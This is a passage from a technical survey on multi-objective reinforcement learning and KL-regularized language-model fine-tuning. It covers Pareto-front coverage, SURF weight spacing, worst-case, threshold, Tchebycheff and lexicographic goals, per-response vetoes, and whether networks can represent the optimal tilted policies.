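They tested CAPQL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The usual reward for these tasks is a sum of several terms, which they treated as separate objectives. They trained each method with five random seeds and measured the average return over ten randomly drawn weight vectors. CAPQL achieved higher returns than the other methods on all four tasks and learned faster.

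Two of the three competitors could choose only among five values for each action dimension, a handicap in controlling a robot. The fairer comparison is with a continuous-action version of envelope Q-learning, another method that uses linear weights. CAPQL also varied far less between seeds than that version. Average return measures how well the policies perform under the weights they are given, so these tests provide little evidence of how much of the front CAPQL covers.

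Lu and colleagues also varied the strength α from 0.02 to 0.8 on Hopper. Larger values made learning faster and more stable, but at 0.8 the final return dropped because the optimum for the augmented reward was too far from the optimum for the original reward.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, object to this distortion. They computed solutions for 100 weight vectors in a fully known problem with four states and two actions. Plain linear weighting found only corners of the front. CAPQL found points between the corners, but its entropy term biased them.

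Their alternative is a smoothed version of Tchebycheff weighting. They prove that each vector of positive weights then has only one optimal value vector, which changes at a bounded rate as the weights change, provided no weight falls below a fixed minimum. The objective contains no KL penalty. Only the algorithm uses KL divergence, to penalize each update for moving away from the previous policy. This limits the step size without changing the optimum.

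On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods by hypervolume. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, against 4.12 for CAPQL and 4.25 for linear weighting. But on a measure of spacing, their method and CAPQL both had an average rank of 3.25, so the more even coverage in the small problem did not carry over to the benchmarks.

The distortion matters if the goal is the Pareto front of the rewards alone, as in CAPQL, where the entropy term is an aid to training. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually also want it to stay close to the reference policy, so the penalty is part of their goal, and the policy that is optimal for the penalized values is the one they want.

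### Even weights, uneven policies

Even when results change continuously with the weight, evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced results. This matters to developers who want to train a handful of models and let users choose among them. Jiang and colleagues analyse the problem for two objectives by treating the result as a point that moves along the front as the weight changes.

Let w be the weight on objective 1, so objective 2 has weight 1 − w, and write J_1′ and J_2′ for the rates at which the optimal penalized values change with w. Since π_w maximizes the weighted sum, a small change in the policy leaves that sum unchanged to first order:

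w J_1′ + (1 − w) J_2′ = 0.

The penalty cancels in J_1 − J_2, which is the expected value of r_1 − r_2. Because the second derivatives of the log-partition function are covariances, this expectation changes at the rate Var(r_1 − r_2)/β, with the variance taken under π_w. Solving the two equations gives

J_1′ = (1 − w) Var(r_1 − r_2)/β and J_2′ = −w Var(r_1 − r_2)/β.

The speed of the point is the length of this vector,

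v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r_1 − r_2)/β,

which is the formula of Jiang and colleagues for a single decision. The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1, so large differences in speed come from the variance. If the two rewards differ by a constant, the variance is zero and the front is a single point.

In the two-arm example the variance is 1.44p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the policy nearly always chooses the same arm. At β = 0.1 the speed is 2.55 at equal weights and 0.036 at either end, a ratio of about 70. In the earlier Gaussian example, tilting does not change the variance, and the speed varies only by a factor of 1.41. Uneven spacing is therefore mainly a problem when β is small compared with the differences in reward, because the policy then concentrates on a few responses. With many prompts, the speed depends on the average of the variances within each prompt, so it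 is steadier if different prompts switch responses at different weights.

To correct the spacing, Jiang and colleagues integrate the speed from 0 to w to get the arc length s(w), the distance the point has travelled along the front. Dividing by the total length gives Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), the fraction of the front the point has covered. For N + 1 evenly spaced points, they choose the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. They call the method SURF, for Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front.

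With five weights and β = 0.1, the two-arm example gives:

| Spacing | Weights on objective 1 | Probability of the first arm | Distances between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.998, 0.953, 0.5, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.05, 0.39, 0.39, 0.05 |
| Even arc length | 0, 0.405, 0.5, 0.595, 1 | 0.998, 0.757, 0.5, 0.243, 0.002 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 |

Whether points on the front are evenly spaced depends on the units of the rewards. SURF measures distance between penalized values without rescaling them, so doubling one reward would change which weights it picks, even if β were adjusted to keep the same policies available. With three or more objectives, the front is a surface, and area replaces length. Jiang and colleagues give the formula for that case but no algorithm.

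### Estimating the spacing during training

The formula gives Φ directly if the rewards of all the actions are known. Otherwise, one can first estimate the rewards from samples. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a single decision in which the first reward rises from 0 to 1 across the actions and the second is 1 minus the fourth power of the first. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the observed rewards. According to their theory, the largest error in Φ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, and the results of 100 repetitions of the experiment were consistent with this rate.

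For a language model, nobody can compute the variance over all responses at every weight, so SURF learns Φ while it trains the policies. It starts with evenly spaced weights and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose weights that are evenly spaced according to the current estimate of Φ.
2. Train one policy per weight for a few steps, starting from the policy of the previous round.
3. Measure the objectives of each policy and add up the straight-line distances between neighbours.
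4. Fit a smooth increasing curve through these totals, and move the estimate of Φ part of the way towards it.

A damping factor sets how far the estimate moves in the last step. Jiang and colleagues use 0.3 in most experiments.

Their convergence theorem concerns a combined error, the largest error in Φ plus a multiple of the largest distance between a trained policy and its exact optimum. If N is large enough and each round trains the policies sufficiently, this error is multiplied by at most 1 − α/4 per round, where α is now the damping factor and is at most 0.5, until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N². The floor exists because straight lines between N + 1 points only approximate a curve.

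With a damping factor of 0.3, each round is guaranteed to reduce the error to at most 0.925 times its previous value, so halving the error could take nine rounds. The required N depends on how uneven the speed is. In a test problem where the unevenness could vary without changing the front, the error of the first estimate grew roughly in proportion to the unevenness, while the error after refinement hardly depended on it.

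### Experiments with SURF

Jiang and colleagues use two measures to compare spacing. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the distances between neighbouring points divided by their mean, and the gap ratio is the largest distance divided by the smallest. Perfectly even spacing gives a coefficient of variation of 0 and a gap ratio of 1.

One of their tests is Deep Sea Treasure, where linear weighting with deterministic policies found only the nearest and furthest treasures. When they allowed stochastic policies and added a KL penalty with β = 1.5 and a uniform reference, weighted sums could produce a range of compromises, although most of the compromises from 16 evenly spaced weights were clumped together.

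| Task | Coefficient of variation, even weights | Coefficient of variation, SURF | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 1.09 | 0.08 | 17.2 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car | 0.73 | 0.44 | 75.0 | 3.75 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.65 | 0.30 | 5.89 | 2.93 |

In Fishwood, an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood. In the mountain car task, a weak car has to reach a hilltop quickly with few pushes in one direction. Spacing the weights better roughly doubled the hypervolume in Deep Sea Treasure but left it almost unchanged in Fishwood, where evenly spaced weights already covered the front well.

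Points can be evenly spaced without being on the Pareto front. In Deep Sea Treasure, averaging the parameters of the two policies at the ends of the front gave the most evenly spaced points, with a gap ratio of 1.04, but these averaged policies were not on the front.

Only the Reddit experiment uses a language model, a summarizer with rewards for quality and faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues trained small adapter modules with PPO and left the rest of the model fixed. After ten shared epochs at equal weights, they trained six policies with evenly spaced weights for 12 more epochs each. For SURF, they started from these policies after five of the 12 epochs and adjusted the four middle weights over seven one-epoch rounds, so each policy had the same amount of training.

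SURF raised the hypervolume slightly and roughly halved both measures of spacing. The evidence is thin, however, because the evaluation used ten batches of 64 prompts from the training data, and the reported spread is over these batches, not over repeated training runs. SURF's gap ratio had a standard deviation of 5.35, larger than its mean, because one unusually short distance can inflate the ratio. The convergence theorem guarantees only a 42 percent reduction in the combined error after seven rounds at a factor of 0.925, so it offers little support for a run this short.

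### Penalties other than KL

Much of the argument works for any penalty βD(π, π_ref) that every objective shares, where D measures distance from the reference policy. Different steps require different properties of D.

| Result | What it requires of D |
|---|---|
| Weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy | Convex |
| Each weight vector has one optimum, which is Pareto-optimal | Strictly convex |
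| The optimum changes continuously with the weights | Strictly convex and continuous |
| The optimum changes at a bounded rate | Strongly convex |
| Different weights give different policies, unless they rank all responses by the same weighted reward up to a constant | Differentiable, with every response kept possible |
| Exponential formula for the optimum and variance formula for the speed | KL divergence |

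The two-arm example shows what changes. The chi-squared divergence sums (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y) over the responses and is strictly convex. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is convex but not strictly so. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities of the first arm are:

| Weight on objective 1 | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
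|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ties return if the penalty is total variation instead of KL. The policy stays at the reference for weights between 5/12 and 7/12, and outside that range it puts all its probability on one arm. At exactly 5/12, every p from 0.5 to 1 is optimal.

The chi-squared penalty gives a unique optimum that moves continuously, but all weights below 1/6 give the same policy, which never chooses the second arm. The speed there is zero, so Φ is flat and has no unique inverse. SURF's convergence theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the same constraints bind at every weight and that the point never stops moving. With a KL penalty, the optimum never gives a possible response zero probability, so only the constraint that probabilities sum to one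 binds. The reversed divergence KL(π_ref, π) also keeps every response possible, although its optimum is not an exponential tilt.

KL has another advantage for language models, which is that penalizing complete responses is the same as penalizing each token, because the KL divergence over complete responses equals the expected sum of the divergences over tokens. Other divergences generally lack this property. For example, a chi-squared penalty on complete responses and one on each token are different objectives with different fronts. Linear weighting still reaches all of both fronts. The penalty on complete responses is convex in their probabilities, and the per-token penalty is covered by the proof by Lu and colleagues, which allows any term that is strongly concave in the action probabilities of each state.

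## Worst-case, constrained and per-response goals

Developers may want something other than the highest weighted average, such as the best result on whichever objective does worst, or a minimum level of safety. Weights can still reach a best policy for any goal that depends only on the penalized values and never gets worse when one of them rises. If a best policy for such a goal isn't Pareto-optimal, some Pareto-optimal policy dominates it and serves the goal at least as well, and every Pareto-optimal policy is a tilt. Developers still have to find the right weights. For goals that judge each response separately, however, even the best choice of weights can produce a policy that falls far short of the best one.

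### The worst-off objective

Suppose the goal is to make the smallest penalized value as large as possible. The smallest entry of a vector is also its smallest weighted average, since all the weight can go on that entry, and Grand-Clément accordingly interprets the worst case as the minimum over all linear weightings. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, treat the problem as a game in which the policy tries to raise the weighted sum and an opponent chooses the weights to lower it. The sum is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so by the minimax theorem the order of play does not matter:

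max_π min_w w·J(π) = min_w max_π w·J(π) = min_w β log Z_w,

where Z_w is the normalizing sum Z for the reward w·r. Let w* be weights that minimize β log Z_w, let V be the minimum, and let π* be a policy with the best worst case. Then

V = min_i J_i(π*) ≤ w*·J(π*) ≤ w*·J(π_w*) = V.

Both inequalities must be equalities, so π* maximizes the weighted sum for w*. Only one policy does that, so π* is the tilt π_w*.

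Finding w* is a small convex problem with one unknown per objective. The derivatives of β log Z_w are the expected rewards of the tilted policy. At the minimum, therefore, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and those with zero weight have at least as much. In the earlier Gaussian example at β = 1, all the weight goes on objective 2, because even with all the weight its expected reward is only 1, compared with 1.5 for objective 1.

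Adding a constant to one reward can change which policy is best in the worst case, but not which is best for a fixed weighted sum. In the three-response example the two rewards are symmetric, so the worst-case weights are equal. If we subtract 0.3 from the second reward, the weights become (0.463, 0.537), and the probabilities of a, b and c change from (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) to (0.277, 0.577, 0.147). Reward models fitted to comparisons have arbitrary zero points, so developers have to set these before they can meaningfully compare rewards to find the worst-off one.

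The worst-case weights also depend on β. With the shifted reward, all the weight goes on objective 2 once β exceeds about 1.1. For large β, β log Z_w is close to the weighted average of the reference policy's expected rewards, which is smallest when all the weight is on the objective with the lowest expected reward. Son and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which a strong penalty spreads the weights out, but this cannot be right for the exact minimizer. Their algorithm starts from equal weights and takes gradient steps that shrink as the penalty grows, which might explain the pattern.

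Without a penalty, several policies can tie for the highest weighted sum, so the right weights may not determine the policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are equal. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability maximizes the weighted sum and gives each objective 1.5 per step on average, but always taking the first action also maximizes the sum and gives the second objective nothing. Park and colleagues break the tie with an entropy bonus of strength α. The optimal policy then takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α))), which approaches one half as α goes to zero.

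The opponent in the game can also choose from a larger class of reward functions. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves, under regularity conditions, that the policy optimal for the minimax reward in such a class also has the best worst case over that class.

With many prompts, it matters whether the worst case applies to the rewards averaged over prompts or to each prompt separately. Suppose two prompts are equally common, β = 1, and the two rewards are independent and normally distributed with variance one under the reference policy. Their means are (0.5, −0.5) on prompt 1 and (−0.5, 0.5) on prompt 2.

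| Weights | Expected rewards on prompts 1 and 2 | KL on each prompt | Lowest average penalized value | Lowest penalized value on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both prompts | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| All on the weaker objective of each prompt | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights are best for the averages. The per-prompt goal still leads to a tilt on every prompt, but the best weights change from prompt to prompt, so no single weight vector produces all the tilts.

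Son and colleagues choose new weights several times within a response. Their algorithm draws several candidate blocks of tokens from the reference model. For each block, trained value functions predict the reward on each objective if the reference model finished the response. The algorithm then adjusts the weights towards the worst case and keeps the block with the highest weighted prediction. In tests with up to ten objectives, it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with. The algorithm aims to raise the worst-case reward of each response rather than the lowest average reward, so these results do not show that fixed weights fall short on the averages.

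### Thresholds

Another common request is to maximize the first objective while keeping the second at or above some level b. If the threshold applies to the penalized value, we attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to it and maximize

J_1(π) + λ( J_2(π) − b ).

Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into a weighted sum, apart from a constant, with weights

w_1 = 1/(1 + λ) and w_2 = λ/(1 + λ).

If some policy exceeds the threshold, there is a multiplier λ for which the solution of the constrained problem maximizes this expression. The maximizer is unique, so the solution is again a tilt. If training on the first objective alone already meets the threshold, λ is zero.

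More often, the threshold applies to the expected reward. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for language models with one or more safety scores. The KL penalty then appears once in the Lagrangian instead of 1 + λ times, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r_1 + λr_2)/β). The weights follow the same formula, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), but the penalty strength is β/(1 + λ) instead of β. The policy is on the reward–KL front, but generally not on the front for fixed penalty β.

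The three-response example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4 shows the difference.

| What must be at least 0.4 | λ | Weights | Penalty strength of the tilt | Probabilities of a, b, c | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second penalized value | 0.93 | 0.518, 0.482 | 0.1 | 0.498, 0.348, 0.153 | 0.560, 0.410 |
| Second expected reward | 0.96 | 0.510, 0.490 | 0.051 | 0.561, 0.374, 0.065 | 0.587, 0.400 |

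Huang and colleagues find the multiplier before they train anything. They minimize the function

D(λ) = β log E_ref[ exp( (r_1 + λ(r_2 − b))/β ) ],

averaged over prompts. It is convex, and its derivative is the amount by which the tilted policy exceeds the threshold. Evaluating it requires only responses from the reference model and their scores, and in one illustration they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then train the language model once on the combined reward. Earlier methods alternated between updating the multiplier and retraining the model, which is expensive and often unstable.

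They also state each threshold as an improvement over the reference model, so the arbitrary zero point of a safety score doesn't matter. Adding a constant to the score changes nothing, even if the constant differs between prompts.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise reduces a limit on harm to a single multiplier, applied during text generation. Agnihotri also fine-tunes language models by maximizing a primary objective with thresholds on the others. Developers may well find a threshold easier to choose than a weight, but thresholds on averages lead to the same family of tilted policies.

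### Tchebycheff weighting

Tchebycheff weighting combines objectives through the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For positive weights v_1, ..., v_m, it minimizes

max_i v_i ( z_i − J_i(π) ),

where z_i is the best attainable value of objective i, plus a tiny constant. With a KL penalty, this best value is β log E_ref[exp(r_i/β)], the result of training on objective i alone.

Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff weights because they separate policies that tie under linear weights, but a KL penalty already removes those ties. With the penalty, each shortfall z_i − J_i(π) is strictly convex in π, and so is the largest weighted shortfall, so every weight vector v selects a single policy. That policy must be Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would do at least as well on every objective and so would also be selected. Conversely, we can select any given Pareto-optimal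 policy π* by setting each v_i in proportion to 1/(z_i − J_i(π*)). This makes all the weighted shortfalls equal, so another policy could reduce the largest one only by improving every objective, which is impossible because π* is Pareto-optimal. Tchebycheff weights and linear weights therefore reach the same Pareto front.

The labels are spaced differently, however. For the two-arm example with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) and a uniform reference, the weights on objective 1 that select each policy are:

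| Probability of the first arm | Linear, β = 0.1 | Tchebycheff, β = 0.1 | Linear, β = 0.01 | Tchebycheff, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

At β = 0.01, the linear weights that cover this range span an interval of 0.02, while the Tchebycheff weights span 0.42. When the penalty is weak, Tchebycheff weighting therefore has the practical advantage in control that Qiu and colleagues describe, although it reaches no additional policies.

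The method requires the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as an input, found that a smoothed version of Tchebycheff weighting performed most robustly on highly non-convex fronts. Its experiments used a moving estimate of the ideal point because the true one is not readily available in reinforcement learning. For KL-regularized fine-tuning, one could estimate each z_i from reference responses or from an extra training run for each objective.

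### Strict priority

Under strict priority, or lexicographic order, the second objective matters only when policies tie for the best value of the first. When the objectives are penalized values, the second has no effect, because the first has a unique maximizer, the tilt for weights (1, 0).

The result may not be what someone who asked for priority wanted. In Qiu and colleagues' example, where two actions have rewards (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), strict priority on expected rewards without a penalty would always choose the second action. With the penalty and a uniform reference, strict priority selects the tilt for weights (1, 0), which gives the two actions equal probability. A developer who wants the second objective to count could require the first to be within some tolerance of its best value and then maximize the second. This is a threshold problem, with a multiplier and weights as before.

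Strict priority also has a foundation in decision theory. Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would accept no chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B violates this assumption. Hausner showed that without it, utilities become vectors ordered lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends his result to Markov decision processes and identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent the preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward can express almost none of the multi-objective tasks it considers.

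These results are compatible with linear weights reaching the whole Pareto front. A reward that represents a preference has to rank all policies correctly, while fine-tuning only has to find the best one. For example, the worst-case goal ranks policies differently from any weighted sum, but its best policy is also optimal for some weighted sum.

### Combining rewards before or after averaging

All the goals so far first average each reward over responses and then combine the averages. One could instead combine the rewards of each response and then average. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the first criterion is the scalarized expected return (SER) and the second is the expected scalarized return (ESR). If u is the function that combines the rewards, they are

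SER: u( E_π[r] ) and ESR: E_π[ u(r) ].

ESR and SER agree when u is a weighted sum. When u is concave, ESR is at most SER by Jensen's inequality, and the two can have very different optimal policies.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates this type of preference with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. In the time available, it can provide three rides in the first, two in the second, or one in each, for total rewards of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). Let u be the geometric mean of the two totals. Choosing between the first two plans by a fair coin flip gives average rewards of (1.5, 1), so its SER is about 1.22, compared with 1 for the balanced plan. But one neighbourhood gets no rides on any day, so the coin flip's ESR is 0, while the balanced plan's is still 1. Peng and colleagues say that SER makes sense for repeated decisions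 but does not optimize the outcome on any particular occasion.

The same thing happens with language models when u is the smaller of two rewards. In the three-response example, the smaller reward is 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c. Maximizing its expected value minus the KL penalty is a single-reward problem, so the solution is a tilt by that reward. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are 1, 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so c has probability 0.965.

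No linear weighting produces a policy close to this one. The weighted reward of c is always 0.4. The weighted rewards of a and b average 0.5, so their multipliers add up to at least 2exp(0.5/β), more than twice c's multiplier of exp(0.4/β). The probability of c is therefore below its reference probability of one third for all weights and all β > 0. The reference policy is better for this goal than any linear weighting, because it gives c more often and has no KL penalty.

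This is a limit of linear weighting, and neither randomization nor the KL penalty removes it. But the missing policy is not on the Pareto front for the penalized values. Its expected reward is about 0.404 on each objective, and its penalized value on each is 0.311, compared with 0.476 for the equal-weight tilt. The smaller of a response's two rewards is an objective that the original list did not include. Developers who care about it can compute it for each response and train on it, alone or in a weighted sum with the others.

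The two criteria are easy to confuse because both involve a minimum. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) distinguishes them in an experiment with five actions and five reward functions. The experiment compares the policy for the pointwise minimum of the rewards with methods that aim to maximize the worst-case average.

Panacea does not distinguish consistently between worst-case and per-response goals. It first defines Tchebycheff weighting on the value vector J(π), and its Theorem 4.1 is about that version. But its RLHF training objective averages the largest weighted shortfall of each response, so the maximum is inside the expectation. With equal weights and ideal rewards of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.5 for a and b and 0.3 for c, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy for this objective gives c with probability 0.79. The version in the theorem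 gives the equal-weight tilt, with probability 0.155 for c. The theorem therefore does not cover the RLHF objective. This does not affect the reported RLHF results, which use linear weighting because the maximum reward can be hard to determine. In Panacea's DPO version, the maximum is outside the expectation, as in the theorem.

Combining rewards per response also complicates longer tasks. Suppose u is the product of two total rewards, and an agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing, (1, 1) is better. If it has already earned (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11. Peng and colleagues use this example to show that the best action depends on past rewards as well as the current state. A language model that can read the whole conversation can account for past rewards if the text shows them.

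### Values that cannot be traded off

The strongest objection to weighted sums is that some values should never be traded for others. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up rewards treats safety, legality and privacy as interchangeable with helpfulness, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe violation. In one of their examples, a hospital's compliance lead urgently needs a board briefing about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. Even a fast and thorough briefing would be unacceptable if it exposed patients' data. Bao, Huang and colleagues want a model to enforce such limits first and optimize everything else within them.

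They also argue that linear weighting cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto front, citing the 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. This part of the objection fails for KL-regularized fine-tuning over all policies, because that paper's warning applies to deterministic policies.

The part about compensation is correct. It concerns what developers average, and it applies to more than weighted sums. In the three-response example, the policy that kept the second expected reward at 0.4 gave response a, which scores 0 on that objective, 56 percent of the time, and frequent refusals made up for it in the average. Bao and colleagues recommend constrained or lexicographic optimization for hard priorities, but constraining averages leads back to a tilted policy that permits the same compensation.

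A veto has to apply to each response. Requiring every response to score at least 0.4 on the second objective rules out response a. The best policy then multiplies the reference probabilities of b and c by exp(r_1/β) and rescales, which gives c with probability 0.982 and b otherwise. Its average second reward is 0.411, hardly different from before, but it never gives a. No linear weighting of the two original rewards gives c more than a third of the time, so none can produce this policy.

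Developers can approximate the veto by subtracting a penalty from the first reward of any response that breaks the rule. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 2 lowers the probability of a to less than one in a million. No finite penalty makes the probability exactly zero, because a tilted policy can still give every response that the reference policy can give. An absolute guarantee requires removing the forbidden responses, for instance with a filter.

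Bao and colleagues also tested four models on 91 synthetic prompts that involve conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty in a way the researchers considered appropriate. The test did not compare ways of combining rewards in training, so it is not evidence about linear weighting. Some of the failures would remain under any formula for combining the objectives. In the hospital example, the model also has to find out whether the person asking is authorized to see the data.

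## Whether a neural network can represent the optimal policies

The concavity argument assumes that mixing two allowed policies with a coin flip gives another allowed policy. This is true when every probability distribution over responses is allowed. But a network can produce only the policies π_θ given by some setting of its parameters θ, and this smaller set may contain two policies without containing their mixture.

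### A family of peaked policies

A network with a single parameter s shows how representation can fail. The reference policy is again uniform, with β = 0.1. The network gives responses a, c and b from the earlier example the scores −5 − s, 0 and s − 5, then exponentiates and rescales these to get probabilities, as language models do. At s = 0, nearly all the probability is on c. Probability shifts towards a as s falls and towards b as s rises, but no value of s makes both a and b likely.

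| Policy | Probabilities of a, c, b | Penalized values |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.299, 0.299 |
| s = −6 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.000 | 0.787, 0.056 |
| s = 6 | 0.000, 0.269, 0.731 | 0.056, 0.787 |
| Equal mixture of the last two (not in the family) | 0.366, 0.269, 0.366 | 0.472, 0.472 |

Moving the peak from c towards a lowers the second penalized value, and moving it towards b lowers the first, so the policy at s = 0 is Pareto-optimal within the family. No weights select it, because its weighted value is always 0.299, while the better of s = −6 and s = 6 always reaches at least 0.421. Those two policies tie for the best value at equal weights, and unequal weights move the selected peak further from c, so linear weighting never selects a policy that gives c more than about 27 percent of the probability.

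This network's policy is stochastic and its objective includes the KL penalty, but weighted sums still miss part of its Pareto front. The mixture in the last row would do better than the policy at s = 0 on both objectives, but the network cannot represent it.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) give an example of this in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent picks a number x and receives two rewards, exp(−(x − 1)²) − 1 and exp(−(x + 1)²) − 1, which are highest at x = 1 and x = −1 respectively. Linear weighting found solutions only at the extremes, which they call a fundamental limitation of the method. Choosing x = 0 gives −0.632 on both objectives, but a fair coin flip between 1 and −1 gives −0.491 on both. Their agent could not learn the coin flip because its policy was a normal distribution, which has only one peak, and they evaluated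 it at its mean. Even if they had sampled from the policy, linear weighting would have missed the best normal distribution centred on zero, which has variance 0.5 and gives −0.571 on both objectives.

Limited capacity can also make the front non-convex, so that linear weighting misses parts of it. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* studies linear networks that predict several quantities from shared features, with a separate output for each task. If there are at least as many shared features as tasks, the network can fit all tasks as well as a linear model can, so there is no trade-off. With fewer features, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. For k tasks and one shared feature, the achievable values form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. In an example with three tasks, a balanced Pareto-optimal solution lies in a valley where surfaces meet, and no weights reach it.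 The paper's remedy is to choose at random between networks.

A larger language model would still have a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because both rewards depend on the same response. But the extra capacity can bring its Pareto front closer to the front attainable when the policy can be any probability distribution, which never curves inward.

### Greedy decoding

Even if training produces exactly the right tilt, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, brings back the limits of deterministic policies. It may also miss the most likely response. Suppose again that a and c begin with the same token and b begins with a different one. At β = 0.1 and weights (0.49, 0.51), the tilted probabilities are 0.381 for a, 0.465 for b and 0.155 for c. Response b is the most likely and has the highest weighted reward. But the first token shared by a and c has probability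 0.535, so greedy decoding takes it and ends up with a. It switches to b only when the second weight exceeds about 0.518.

### Which policies the network needs

A language model cannot literally meet the Panacea theorem's assumption that it can represent every distribution over responses, though Zhong and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions "easy to satisfy". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, and a distribution over them has almost as many free probabilities. A smooth function of a few billion parameters cannot cover a space with so many more dimensions. Panacea trains even fewer parameters, because it trains only small adapter matrices. Zhong and colleagues note that a standard rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters.

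The conclusion holds under a much weaker assumption, that the network can represent every tilted policy. No policy dominates a tilted policy. For any other policy the network can represent, some tilted policy dominates it, and the network can represent that one too. The Pareto front of the policies the network can represent is therefore the same as the front for all distributions, even if the network cannot represent any mixtures.

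With m rewards and a fixed β, the optimal policies form a set of at most m − 1 dimensions, which is tiny compared with the space of all distributions, but even one of these policies can be hard to represent. To give a token the right probability, the network has to predict the average of exp(w·r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the response. If the reward is for a correct answer at the end of a long calculation, the network has to estimate early on which lines of reasoning will succeed.

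### How close is close enough

In practice, a trained policy π will fall short of the optimum for its weights by some amount ε. The formula for the shortfall then gives

KL(π, π_w) = ε/β,

so a small shortfall means that the policy is close to the tilt. It does not mean that π is Pareto-optimal. Only tilts are, and another policy may dominate π.

If π′ dominates π, the weighted sum of its gains over π is at most ε, because π′ cannot exceed the optimum. So no policy can beat π by more than ε on every objective at once. But the gain on objective i alone can be as large as ε/w_i, which gives no limit when the weight is zero. In the three-response example with weights (1, 0), the policy that always gives a falls short of the tilt by only 0.00025 on the first penalized value but by 0.0028 on the second, about 11 times as much.

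A second bound covers small and zero weights. The penalty cancels in J_i − w·J, which leaves the expected value of r_i − w·r. Let R_i be the range of this quantity over the responses. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most √(ε/(2β)), so

J_i(π_w) − J_i(π) ≤ ε + R_i √(ε/(2β)).

This also limits how much linear weighting can miss. Suppose that for every weight vector, training finds a policy in the family with a shortfall of at most ε. For any other policy the network can represent, some tilt is at least as good on every objective, and the policy trained with the same weights as that tilt is worse than it by at most the bound. The family's front may still have dents, but none deeper than the bound. With β = 0.1, R_i = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.072. Because of the square root, making the bound ten times smaller requires an ε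 about 100 times smaller.

Developers usually cannot measure ε for a language model because they cannot compute the exact optimum, β log Z. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the Pareto front relative to the parameters that a given fine-tuning procedure can reach. A method on that front can still be far from the front for all distributions.

### Whether training finds the best parameters

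Even if a network can represent the optimal policies, training may not find them. The weighted objective is concave in the policy's probabilities, but training adjusts the network's parameters θ, in which the objective is generally not concave.

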